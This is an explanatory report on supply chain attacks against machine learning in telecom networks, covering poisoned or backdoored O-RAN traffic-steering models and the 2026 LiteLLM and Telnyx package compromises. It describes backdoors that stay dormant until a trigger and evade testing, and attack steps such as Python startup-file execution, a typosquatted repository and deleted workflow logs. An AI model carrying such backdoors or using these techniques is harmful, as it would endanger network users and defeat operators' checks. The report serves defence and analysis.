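# Supply chain attacks on the machine learning software and hardware used in telecom networks

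## AI in telecom networks and the components it is built from

A supply chain attack corrupts a piece of software or hardware before the victim installs it as a trusted part. Telecom operators are exposed to such attacks because the machine learning in their networks consists largely of parts that other organisations make, including Python packages from public servers, models from outside developers, and servers and chips from a few manufacturers. Even an operator that guards its own accounts and masts well can install a corrupted part.

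### Where operators use AI

In a mobile network, central systems called the core authenticate subscribers and route their traffic. The radio access network (RAN) is the antennas and base-station equipment that exchange signals with phones. For decades a few vendors sold the RAN as one closed product. In 2018 AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance to change that (Broadband Breakfast, *8 Years After Its Founding at Mobile World Congress*, 2026). O-RAN is an open design in which parts from different suppliers connect through published interfaces. It splits the base station into a radio unit at the cell site and two other units that can run as software on ordinary servers. Rakuten Mobile in Japan now runs 350,000 cells on multi-vendor equipment of this kind.

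O-RAN also adds a software platform for AI, the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which hosts control programs roughly as a phone hosts apps. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the time limits for the two versions of the RIC. The near-real-time RIC runs xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time RIC runs rApps, which take longer than a second and set policy for the wider network. Both kinds of program rely on KPI telemetry, the stream of network measurements such as bitrate and error rate. Companies other than the operator and the equipment vendor can write these programs. For example, Aira Technologies (2026), a small American software company, described an rApp that was written by its generative AI tool and ran on Ericsson's platform in a test environment modelled on AT&T's network.

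AI-RAN, a newer idea, runs radio processing and AI workloads on the same accelerated servers, which have chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do many calculations in parallel. Nokia (2026) reported in October that the Finnish operator Elisa had run voice, mobile data and video analytics at once on one such platform in Helsinki. According to TelecomTV's *Nvidia boasts greater AI-RAN and AI factory traction with telcos* (2026), nearly 20 operators have announced AI-RAN work with Nokia's software and Nvidia's hardware, and T-Mobile US has made a call over its commercial network in Bellevue, Washington. Most of this is still trial work. Deutsche Telekom typically got 10% to 15% more uplink throughput in the laboratory and plans a field trial in 2027, when BT also plans a live trial in Birmingham. The server maker Supermicro says the equipment is meant for everything from individual cell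 sites to central hubs.

Telecom companies also use language models in network operations and customer service. Nokia is building agents, which are language models that can call tools and carry out steps on their own, to manage fixed, radio, core and transport networks. It builds them on Nemotron, a family of models from Nvidia. TelecomTV reports that Cisco has fine-tuned Nemotron models for its network automation software and that BT is adopting them to inspect photographs of field installations. It also reports that the Indian IT company TCS is working with operators on Nemotron agents that diagnose and repair faults, and on multilingual voice services. A corrupted Nemotron release could reach all of these systems.

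### One system, layer by layer

Traffic steering is an example of a network task whose AI systems involve many parties. It means choosing which cell serves each phone. Operators use it to balance load, separate users with different service needs or save energy, as *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (2023) explains.

Published designs for traffic steering divide the work among several programs. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) describes a design in which an rApp monitors the network over the long term and sends down preferences for particular phones. A monitoring xApp collects measurements from the base stations and stores them in a shared database. A prediction xApp reads the database and forecasts the throughput a phone would get in its current cell and in each neighbouring cell. A steering xApp uses the forecasts to decide whether to move the phone. In *Programmable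 and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks* (2022), the steering xApp subscribes to telemetry by sending the base station a list of the measurements it needs and the interval at which to report them. The preferences affect which cell a phone uses. In the tests in *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation*, a phone spent 75% of the time on a cell that the policy marked as preferred and 25% on one that it marked to avoid.

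*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) describes a simpler version with a single xApp. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward) uses recent telemetry to forecast how busy each cell will be. If the phone's current cell is heading for congestion, the xApp orders a handover to a quieter one. The forecast depends on at least nine layers of components.

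| Layer | In the traffic-steering xApp | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past telemetry: load, bitrate and signal quality, cell by cell | The operator's own network, or a vendor with data from elsewhere |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that make up the model | The operator, the xApp vendor or an outside model developer |
| Model file | The weights saved to disk, sometimes as a pickle, a Python format that can run code when it is opened | Whoever trained the model, sometimes by way of a public repository such as Hugging Face |
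| Framework | The library that loads the file and does the arithmetic, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow | Open-source projects that Meta and Google began |
| Packages | The dependencies, meaning other software that the framework and the xApp need, and the dependencies of those | Many separate maintainers, through registries such as PyPI, the public server for Python packages |
| Container | A sealed bundle of the program and its libraries, which the RIC platform starts | The xApp vendor, usually on top of someone else's base image |
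| Driver | The software through which the operating system hands work to an accelerator | The chip maker, such as Nvidia |
| Firmware | The low-level software that starts and manages the server before the operating system loads | The server maker and its own suppliers |
| Chip | The processor that runs the calculation | Designers such as Intel and Nvidia, and the factories that manufacture for them |

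The top of the table varies most from case to case. Mayhoub and colleagues write that operators usually train models in the management layer because it has a view of the whole network. *Intelligent Traffic Steering in Beyond 5G Open RAN* (2022) follows that pattern, with its LSTM load forecaster on an AI server inside the management system. But Katsis and colleagues point out that a vendor may train the model elsewhere and sell it ready for use or further tuning, in which case the operator may never see the training data.

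Lower down, the suppliers are manufacturers, and they are easier to name. TelecomTV's *MWC26* (2026) lists them for a system that Vodafone has tested: radio software from Samsung, a cloud platform from Wind River, servers from Dell and a chip from Intel. RCR Wireless' *Samsung completes first commercial call using vRAN* (2026) gives nearly the same list for a large American operator's live network, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise in Dell's place. Those machines run base-station software and not a steering xApp, but an xApp needs the same kinds of layers beneath it. (A small LSTM may run perfectly well on an ordinary processor, and then the accelerator driver drops out of the list.)

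Few of these suppliers have a contract with the operator, which buys an xApp from one company and servers from another. The maintainer of a small Python package four steps down the dependency list has probably never heard of either company.

### Attacks, accidents and manipulated inputs

Suppose the steering xApp starts sending phones to the wrong cells. Several quite different things could have happened.

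An attacker may have corrupted a layer before the operator installed it. Katsis and colleagues describe a case in which a poisoned model forecasts congestion in nearly empty cells, the xApp moves phones from them into cells that are already full, and the failure spreads as those cells turn users away. The attacker does not have to alter the model itself. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) lists malicious model packages, dependencies, and xApps or rApps as forms of AI supply chain attack in O-RAN. *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture* (2024) adds the container image, where an attacker can insert code and extract private keys.

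Flaws in supplied code can also be accidental. In 2023 researchers disclosed CVE-2023-40997 (its number in the public catalogue of software flaws), a memory error in the library that passes messages between programs on the O-RAN Software Community's open-source RIC. A remote attacker can crash the library by sending a malformed packet. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) finds that memory errors and resource exhaustion are both common among the known flaws in O-RAN software, as one would expect from ordinary programming errors. Katsis and colleagues cite CVE-2023-40997 to support their claim that threats from malicious vendors are more than theoretical, but it is weak support because it is evidence only that supplied code can fail, not that a supplier has ever planted malicious code.

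Attackers can also feed false inputs to a system whose components are all exactly as their makers shipped them. The O-RAN Alliance's security group describes attackers who add small, calculated disturbances to the radio signal. These reach the RIC as distorted telemetry and cause a steering model to make bad decisions. Checking the xApp before installation would not detect this attack, because it targets the running system and leaves the xApp unchanged.

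These categories overlap when an accidental flaw gives an attacker a way in. The flaw may be in a component the operator has already installed. Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, written with AT&T, names Heartbleed (2014) and Log4j (2021), two flaws in widely used open-source software, as the events that made the industry take notice. The flaw may also be upstream, in the systems that produce the software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes configuration errors in TensorFlow's automated build system that would have let an outsider produce malicious releases of the framework, and so carry out a supply chain attack on everyone downstream.

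Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, also argue that for an attacker who already has access, tampering with the AI portion of a system is often more practical than working out a mathematical disturbance to its inputs. A supply chain attack is one way to get that access.

### Three questions to ask of any component

The components in each layer of the table can be checked for integrity (whether the component is unchanged since its publisher released it), provenance (whether it came from its stated source), and behaviour (whether it behaves as it should). A component can pass any two of these checks and fail the third.

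A cryptographic hash lets an operator check a file's integrity. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length; the common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in the steering model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first. The vendor publishes the hash, the operator computes it again on the file that arrived, and a match means that the two files are identical. However, an attacker who controls the vendor's download page can replace both the file and the hash, and the operator will still see a match.

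A digital signature closes that gap by tying the hash to a key. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out the matching public key. For a file *m* with hash *H(m)*, the publisher computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*)

and ships *s* with the file. The operator recomputes *H(m)* and runs Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. A valid signature therefore answers the integrity question and part of the provenance question, namely who approved the file. It leaves open how they built the file and from what. It also depends on the key staying secret and on the operator having the right public key to begin with.

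The standard example is the attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. According to Katsis and colleagues, attackers inserted malicious code into its product before the build and signing steps, so the company signed a corrupted release. Customers who checked the signature could confirm that the release came from SolarWinds, but not that it was free of malicious code.

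Fuller provenance records also state which build system produced a file and from which source code. Chiu (2026), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications*, proposes that operators refuse an xApp update unless its signer, hash and recorded builder all match an approved list. That would stop a tampered image that an attacker had placed on a download server. It would do less against an attacker who had compromised the approved build system, since the record would correctly name the approved builder. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, packages and versions in a system, helps an operator find out what it has, but a model on an accurate list can still be poisoned.

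Behaviour is the hardest of the three to check for AI. An engineer can read ordinary source code, at least in principle, but the steering LSTM is a block of numbers with no readable instruction such as "report congestion when the cell is empty". Katsis and colleagues suggest that vendors supply benchmark data and a description of the training data so that the operator can first test the model in a controlled environment. These tests should catch a model that performs badly, but they can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. The backdoor will go undetected if the tests never include the trigger.

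### Why telecom raises the stakes

An xApp that acts within a second leaves no time for a person to approve each decision, and its commands go to equipment that carries live calls. Through the standard O-RAN interfaces, it can also track an individual phone's signal quality, throughput and movements from cell to cell, so a corrupted xApp could spy on users without disrupting the network.

AI-RAN would put accelerated servers at cell sites, most of which have no staff, and Ericsson describes pushing updates to tens of thousands of network elements. An operator cannot send a technician to inspect each one, so it has to trust what the machine reports about itself, which corrupted firmware might falsify. Even crude physical tampering is a risk. Katsis and colleagues cite work in which repeatedly cutting the power to an unsecured radio unit produced odd telemetry that could mislead detection models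 elsewhere in the network.

Having many suppliers can both help and hurt security. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that xApps and rApps from many vendors may carry backdoors, inserted either by the vendor or by someone who broke into its development process, and that vendors share no transparent standard for verifying models. A closed network from a single vendor also has a supply chain, and a bad update from that vendor would reach the whole network. Ericsson's paper adds that open interfaces can bring security flaws to light sooner. O-RAN seems to increase the number of places where an attack could enter and reduce the share of the network that any one of them reaches, though nobody appears to have measured this trade-off.

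Equipment life is the least well documented of these reasons. Nokia advertises software improvements to its AI-RAN platform through 2027 and 2028 as a way for operators to rely less on replacing hardware. This is a vendor's plan, not a measured service life. Under that plan, a server with a hidden change in its firmware or chip could stay in the network through several generations of software, and no software update would remove a change in the chip.

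### Known victims

None of the works cited above reports an attacker harming a live mobile network through its AI supply chain. Katsis and colleagues describe congested cells only as a worked example. Chiu calls xApps and rApps a "plausible entry point" for such attacks and tests the proposed checks on three invented scenarios. Most of these works are surveys and design studies, so the lack of reported cases does not show that none have occurred.

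The closest real event in these sources is Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that American authorities attribute to the Chinese state. Ericsson's paper cites it as proof that a state can keep intruders in several operators' networks at once for a long time. The campaign shows that capable attackers want access to mobile networks, but the paper does not connect it to any AI component.

The absence of known cases is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an attack. Ericsson's paper describes security for AI in telecom as being in an "early, formative phase" and says that attacks on models are difficult to detect because models change with training and new data. An operator whose steering xApp kept sending phones to full cells would most likely suspect a stale model and retrain it. If an attacker had poisoned the weights, retraining from clean data might fix the problem without the operator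 ever learning of the attack.

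## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to language models. In March they used stolen credentials to upload the versions themselves. The project then rebuilt its release process around controls that security specialists commonly recommend, but in October the rebuilt process itself produced a malicious version. Much of the hard evidence about attacks on AI components comes from software packages, because investigators can take a malicious package apart and read it, which is much more difficult with a poisoned model.

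### What LiteLLM is and why it holds valuable keys

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that sell access to language models each have their own interface. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between those interfaces and an organisation's programs. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, describes it as a translator that converts requests for more than 100 models into the format OpenAI uses. An organisation can load LiteLLM as a library inside a single program or run it as a proxy, a server that connects all its programs to the models.

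A gateway shows each provider whose account it is using by sending an API key, a secret string that the provider issues to a customer. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, LiteLLM stores the keys for every AI provider an organisation uses, controls user permissions and tracks costs. A thief who breaks into one LiteLLM server can therefore take all of those keys. The software is also widely used. ITPro reports 97 million downloads a month, and Wiz found it in 36% of the cloud environments in its data.

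A telecom operator whose network and customer-service agents use models from several providers needs a tool like LiteLLM. It may also have LiteLLM installed without choosing it, since agent frameworks and similar tools can install it as a transitive dependency. But the published accounts of the two attacks do not name any network operator that ran LiteLLM. They show how an attack on such a component works, but they are not evidence of harm to a telecom network.

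### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM and Telnyx

The March attack began with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. Thousands of software projects run Trivy inside their build pipelines, the automated scripts that test, package and publish their code. According to Trend Micro (2026), a scanner is a useful target because it needs broad read access, including to configuration files, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs) and the memory of the build machine. Pipelines often keep their passwords in those places.

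In late February an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow at Trivy and stole a token, a string that works as a password for a program. Trend Micro reports that Aqua did not fully replace its credentials afterwards. On 19 March, at 17:43 UTC, attackers changed release tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, the ready-made component that runs the scanner in pipelines on the code-hosting site GitHub. A tag is a label that points to one copy of the code, and anyone with enough access can point it to another. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the tags now led to a malicious release, version 0.69.4, which collected credentials from the machines it ran on. A project could receive this version without any change to its own files.

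LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project believes the compromise started there, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes it to an API token exposed through the exploited Trivy dependency. Sources disagree on how the compromised Trivy reached LiteLLM. Snyk says LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy through apt, a standard Linux installer, without fixing the version. *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days* (2026) blames a "mutable reference" to the Trivy GitHub Action, meaning a tag that attackers could move. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* doubts both explanations, because apt was serving a clean copy of Trivy and LiteLLM did not use the action. The link to Trivy is better supported than either route, partly because the malicious LiteLLM releases carried the same credential stealer as the Trivy attack (Akamai, 2026).

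Researchers call the group behind the campaign TeamPCP. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, to KICS, Checkmarx's code scanner. LiteLLM came next. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's build pipeline and uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by version 1.82.8. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* emphasises that the malicious code was in the PyPI package but not in the GitHub source, so customers could not have found it by reading the source.

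The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give remote access to servers) and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Boost Security found that the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the attack, deface 15 of the organisation's repositories and make 70 private ones public.

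Three days later, on 27 March, malicious versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 of the telnyx package appeared on PyPI. Telnyx is a telephone and messaging platform whose customers install the package so that their programs can place calls and send texts. This was the closest the campaign came to telecom, but a package like this runs on customers' machines, not in the network that carries the calls, so the malicious code threatened the platform's customers first.

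### Why malware ran on machines that never used LiteLLM

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that malicious LiteLLM version 1.82.7 hid its code in the proxy server file, so the code ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. The other malicious version, 1.82.8, added a second file, litellm_init.pth, which let the code run without that part being loaded.

When Python starts, it processes every .pth file in the folder that holds installed packages. These files normally tell Python about other folders to search for packages. But Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import", and it does this before running the user's program. An attacker who gets a .pth file into that folder can therefore run code every time anyone starts that copy of Python. A server that had LiteLLM installed but unused would run the malware when it started a Python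 backup script.

Removing the malware was difficult for the same reason. Python packages are usually uninstalled with pip, itself a Python program. The October release also used startup files. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, repeats the project's warning not to run pip first, because every start of Python would launch the malicious scripts again. Users had to delete the files directly from the command line.

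The startup file also led to the discovery of the March attack. The payload launched a new Python process, which processed the same .pth file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. According to Snyk, this happened to a developer named McMahon, who traced the crash to the new package and published his findings. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy commented that the attack was discovered only because of this bug, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* concludes that it could otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

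### Who installed the March versions

LiteLLM says the two versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. According to PyPI figures relayed by lilMONSTER (2026), a small security consultancy, PyPI took 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine LiteLLM and 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine Telnyx, and users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI's times are probably more accurate because it runs the server. LiteLLM's own advice also covers more than 40 minutes, telling anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the LiteLLM team and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. An operator searching its logs loses little by using the longest of these periods.

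Developers who had pinned LiteLLM to a safe version did not install the compromised releases. By default, pip installs the newest version on PyPI, but a developer who requests version 1.82.6 gets that version even if attackers have uploaded newer ones. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because the project built it from a list of exact versions and did not use the compromised PyPI packages. According to lilMONSTER, 40% to 50% of users had not pinned their version.

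An operator needs a lock file that fixes the version of every package its software depends on, including those its developers did not choose directly. LiteLLM warned that some victims might have received its package as a transitive dependency, through another tool that did not fix the version. The tools that build the software also need fixed versions, because tags like Trivy's can be moved to different code.

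### The 153 GB archive

The list of victims stayed private for months, and G DATA's *Supply chain attack on AI infrastructure* (2026) notes that it became known only through a later report by CloudSEK, a threat intelligence firm. In August another firm, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500.

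Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* names AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce among the companies. None is a mobile operator, but these are only four of 2,488 names, so the archive may still include one. Samsung and Cisco supply operators, but the article does not connect the stolen data to their telecom products. A domain's presence in such an archive could reflect the theft of anything from a single employee's login to a build server's credentials.

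The delay before thieves use stolen credentials matters more to a supplier's customers than the count does. The credentials keep working until someone revokes them, and G DATA warns that thieves may wait before using them. Akamai says that a ransomware group called Vect has announced a partnership with TeamPCP. If a company that writes xApps had LiteLLM on its build server in March and never replaced its keys, an attacker could have used them months later to alter an xApp, and the operator that installed it would have had no reason to suspect LiteLLM. No published case follows this path, but the campaign moved from Trivy to LiteLLM in much the same way.

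### October: a malicious release from the official pipeline

LiteLLM announced a new build pipeline on 30 March, six days after the attack. IT-Administrator reports that by October the project ran its releases through a private repository, signed its container images, prevented changes to image tags and let only one account publish, which was tied to a particular laptop in the office. It had also adopted trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts releases from a named build pipeline without requiring a long-lived password or token.

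With trusted publishing, the maintainers tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived signed statement that identifies it. The workflow sends the statement to PyPI, which checks it against those details and returns an upload token that soon expires. The project needs no permanent token that a corrupted scanner could steal. This would have blocked the direct uploads in March if the project had also deleted its old tokens.

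The October attacker took control of the pipeline itself. The most reliable account is the root-cause analysis that LiteLLM published on 23 October, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes at length. On 27 May someone at the project committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product. The team flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

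The Agent Platform proposed code changes using a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full powers. A service account with narrow permissions would have been enough. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to get into the platform and extract the token, which gave them control of every repository in the organisation. The attacker then added workflows designed to leak secrets and used them to obtain similar tokens belonging to two engineers.

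Early news reports describe the first step differently. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the tokens had come from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server, where the coding assistant Claude Code had sometimes written them. LiteLLM later warned that some of its early assumptions were wrong or incomplete and made the 23 October analysis the definitive record. Other details of the release, including the branch protection and deleted logs described below, come from the first-day account.

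Early in the week of the attack, LiteLLM temporarily loosened its approval rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because two engineers needed to deliver bug fixes for older versions to customers every day. On Wednesday 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to turn off branch protection, the GitHub setting that restricts who can change important code and how. The attacker then replaced the release workflow with one that fetched its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. The attacker started the release with one stolen account, approved it with a second and deleted the workflow logs with a third.

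Version 1.107.0 was available on PyPI from 11:39 UTC until 13:23, according to LiteLLM, or until PyPI quarantined it at 13:20, according to Wiz. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of it. The malicious container images were available from 11:46 to 14:20 under tags including "latest" and "main-stable", which many users follow automatically. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud and server credentials and the login files of AI coding assistants, and tried to read the database where a LiteLLM proxy stores its provider keys. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run AI models at the account owner's expense.

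### What each control established

Several controls worked as designed and still let the release through. Trusted publishing correctly established that the upload came from LiteLLM's registered pipeline, but it does not verify who controls that pipeline or what code it has fetched. It did close the route the attackers had used in March, so the October attacker had to do more work.

The image signature was also accurate but of little help. LiteLLM had been signing its images with a stored key and cosign, a widely used signing tool. As at SolarWinds, the attacker corrupted the release before the signing step, so its signature was valid. The project replaced the key on 23 October and in November moved to keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the pipeline through a short-lived certificate. This removes a secret that a thief could copy, but it would not have stopped version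 1.107.0, because the hijacked pipeline would have obtained a valid certificate too. A signed model file has the same weakness if an attacker controls the system that signs it.

The laptop rule was different, because LiteLLM had relaxed it. The original rule established that a person at one physical machine had approved the release, which a remote attacker with stolen tokens could not easily fake. The temporary replacement was supposed to require two people, but it only required two accounts, and the attacker had both. The old rule would have been a bigger obstacle, but it might not have prevented the attack, because the attacker had an owner's token, and owners on GitHub can normally edit approval rules as well as branch protection. The attacker had held that access since 10 October and could have watched for a convenient moment, so the timing may not be a coincidence.

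The attacker used the owner's token to switch off branch protection, a setting that does little to stop someone with that access. The ban on changing image tags did not apply, because 1.107.0 was a new version and "latest" is meant to move with each release.

The clearest failure was that the leaked key, which the team detected in May, stayed valid until October. Revoking it in that time would have cut off the attacker's route to the owner's token. The project called the incident a strong illustration of the risks of "failing to rotate a potentially exposed key".

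### Whether a provenance check would have caught it

After the March attack, LiteLLM promised build provenance records so that users could check that a release "came from us". It planned to follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a common standard for these records. Version 1.107.0 came from LiteLLM's pipeline, so it would have passed a check that verified only its origin.

The records did contain a clue. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. Whether an automatic check would have rejected the image depends on which field it compared:

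| What the check compares | Expected value | Likely result for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | LiteLLM's signing key | Pass |
| Builder | LiteLLM's release pipeline | Pass |
| Source repository | Exactly BerriAI/litellm | Fail |

A person skimming the record could easily miss the hyphen, but a strict rule for the source repository would compare the names exactly and would probably have blocked the image. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a rule against version 1.107.0. The reported clue concerns the container image, not the PyPI package. A rule for the package that checked only the registered publisher would have let it through, since the publisher was genuine.

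The check also depends on the build platform writing the record outside the workflow's control, so that an attacker who edits the workflow cannot change the source field. If the workflow writes its own record, a more careful attacker could enter the correct name. The stricter levels of SLSA are largely meant to prevent this.

Chiu's approved list for xApp updates would have held back 1.107.0, along with every legitimate update, until a person decided whether to add it. The signer and builder would have matched the list, but the hash would not, because nobody had yet approved the hash of a new release. The decision would then have depended on what that person checked, and the source field would have been the right thing to check.

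Users could also compare the package with the public source code. This would have worked in March, when the repository was clean, and IT-Administrator reports that the official source tag for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware either. After the March attack, LiteLLM itself checked its published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 against the corresponding code. The October malware was harder to judge this way because it was compiled, or translated into machine instructions that people cannot easily read. LiteLLM had been moving parts of its software to Rust, a compiled language, so a compiled file in the package would not have been suspicious in itself, but the unexpected startup files would have been.

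### The odds of installing version 1.107.0

Short exposure times sound reassuring, but automated systems install packages at all hours. Take a pipeline that rebuilds its software at regular intervals and always installs the newest LiteLLM. If the malicious version is available for *L* minutes and the pipeline rebuilds every *T* minutes, starting from a random time, the chance that at least one build installs it is

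*p* = min(1, *L* / *T*)

The release was available for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23. A pipeline that rebuilt once a day therefore had a 7.2% chance (104/1,440 minutes) of installing it. A pipeline that rebuilt every hour was certain to install it, because the window was longer than the time between builds. The same calculation gives the chances for the other releases.

| Malicious release | Time available | Daily rebuild | Every six hours | Hourly |
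|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March (project's figure) | About 40 min | 2.8% | 11% | 67% |
| LiteLLM, March (PyPI's figure) | 152 min | 10.6% | 42% | Certain |
| Telnyx, March (PyPI's figure) | 222 min | 15.4% | 62% | Certain |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, PyPI | 104 min | 7.2% | 29% | Certain |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, container images | 154 min | 10.7% | 43% | Certain |

Organisations usually have more than one pipeline. If ten pipelines each rebuild once a day at independent random times, the chance that at least one installed version 1.107.0 from PyPI is 1 − (1 − 0.072)¹⁰, or about 53%. Real schedules are not random, so the risk depends on when each pipeline rebuilds. A server in Frankfurt that rebuilds at 2 p.m. fell within the window, while one that rebuilds at 2 a.m. missed it.

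For a telecom operator, the number of machines each pipeline supplies matters as much as the chance of infection. If one central pipeline builds the software for tens of thousands of network elements, a 7.2% chance means that probably no sites receive the malware, but otherwise the whole network might. PyPI's quarantine would not help at that point, because it prevents new downloads but leaves installed copies running until the operator replaces them.

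The download figures give a rough idea of how many users were exposed. Socket, a supply chain security firm, puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, which would be roughly 237,000 in 104 minutes. The 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0 are about a fifth of that. The rest were presumably of older versions, many of them pinned. This is only an estimate, since traffic varies through the day and download counts include automated copying by mirrors and security scanners.

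### Pinning, waiting and late security fixes

Pinning to an older version protected users in both attacks. But pinning only the version number left a gap that PyPI narrowed in July 2026. A PyPI release can contain several files, for example one for each operating system, and until July a project could add files to a release years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a new file, built for an operator's type of machine, to a version the operator had pinned and used safely for a year. Because pip gives priority to files that closely match the machine, it could have installed the attacker's file under the approved version number.

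PyPI now rejects new files for any release older than 14 days. It knows of no attacker who had added files to an old release, and attributes this to attackers not having realised it was possible. Larson, the security developer who announced the change, and his colleagues had to weigh it against the needs of projects that add files late for good reasons, typically to support a new version of Python. According to the discussion thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, 1,295 projects had added a file 14 days or more after the initial release, counting releases since 2025, and 2,478 had done so after a day or more, so a one-day limit would have affected about twice as many projects. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added support for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026).

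The limit would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because both used new version numbers. It also gives no protection during the first 14 days. Pinning each file's hash as well as the version number protects those days too, because pip then refuses any file the operator has not approved. For container images, the equivalent is to name the image by its hash instead of a tag such as "latest".

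A team that pins its dependencies must still decide when to accept a new version. One approach is to install a release only after it has been public for some days, so that others have time to find problems. Version 26.0 of pip, released in January 2026, added an option that ignores packages uploaded after a given date (ichard26, 2026, *What's new in pip 26.0*). The option is mainly for repairing old projects and reproducing builds, but a pipeline can set the date to, say, three days before each build. Even a one-day wait would have excluded all five malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, since PyPI removed each of them within four hours.

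Waiting only helps if someone else finds the malicious code first. In March, a developer found it after a mistake in the malware crashed their computer. In October, several security companies quickly published analyses, which is more encouraging. But the table includes only attacks that people noticed, and a quieter malicious release might go undetected for longer than any reasonable wait.

Waiting also delays security fixes, as the LiteLLM case shows. After the March attack, the project advised users to pin to a safe version such as 1.82.6. In April it disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the code that checks API keys, which could let an attacker slip commands into the proxy's database. According to LiteLLM, the flaw affected versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6. An operator that had followed the March advice by pinning to 1.82.6 and had not updated since was therefore running vulnerable software,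 with its provider keys stored in the same kind of database that the October malware tried to read.

LiteLLM argues that delay has become more dangerous because AI agents can turn a public fix into a working attack before users have upgraded. In response, it opened a private registry in November, where it plans to give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before it publishes them. Enterprise customers who already used a private release channel escaped the October attack. The drawback of the registry is that users who rely only on the public version will get fixes for the most severe flaws later.

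A short wait before installing new versions is better than a long wait or none, because the two risks play out over different lengths of time. All five malicious versions were gone within hours, so waiting one to three days would have avoided them with little delay to ordinary updates. The operator can make an exception for an urgent fix if someone reads the advisory, checks the source repository in the build record and installs the new version on a test system with no real credentials. These checks matter because an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix, and LiteLLM had loosened its own approval rule that October so that fixes could reach customers faster.

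## Malicious code inside PyTorch and other frameworks

The malicious LiteLLM releases stole keys from the machines around a model. Malicious code inside a framework can reach more, because the framework handles the model's data, weights and outputs in every calculation. In the two known attacks on packages around PyTorch, the malicious code targeted credentials and files, not the models. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that code inside a framework can also change what a model learns or produces.

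### What a framework does with a model

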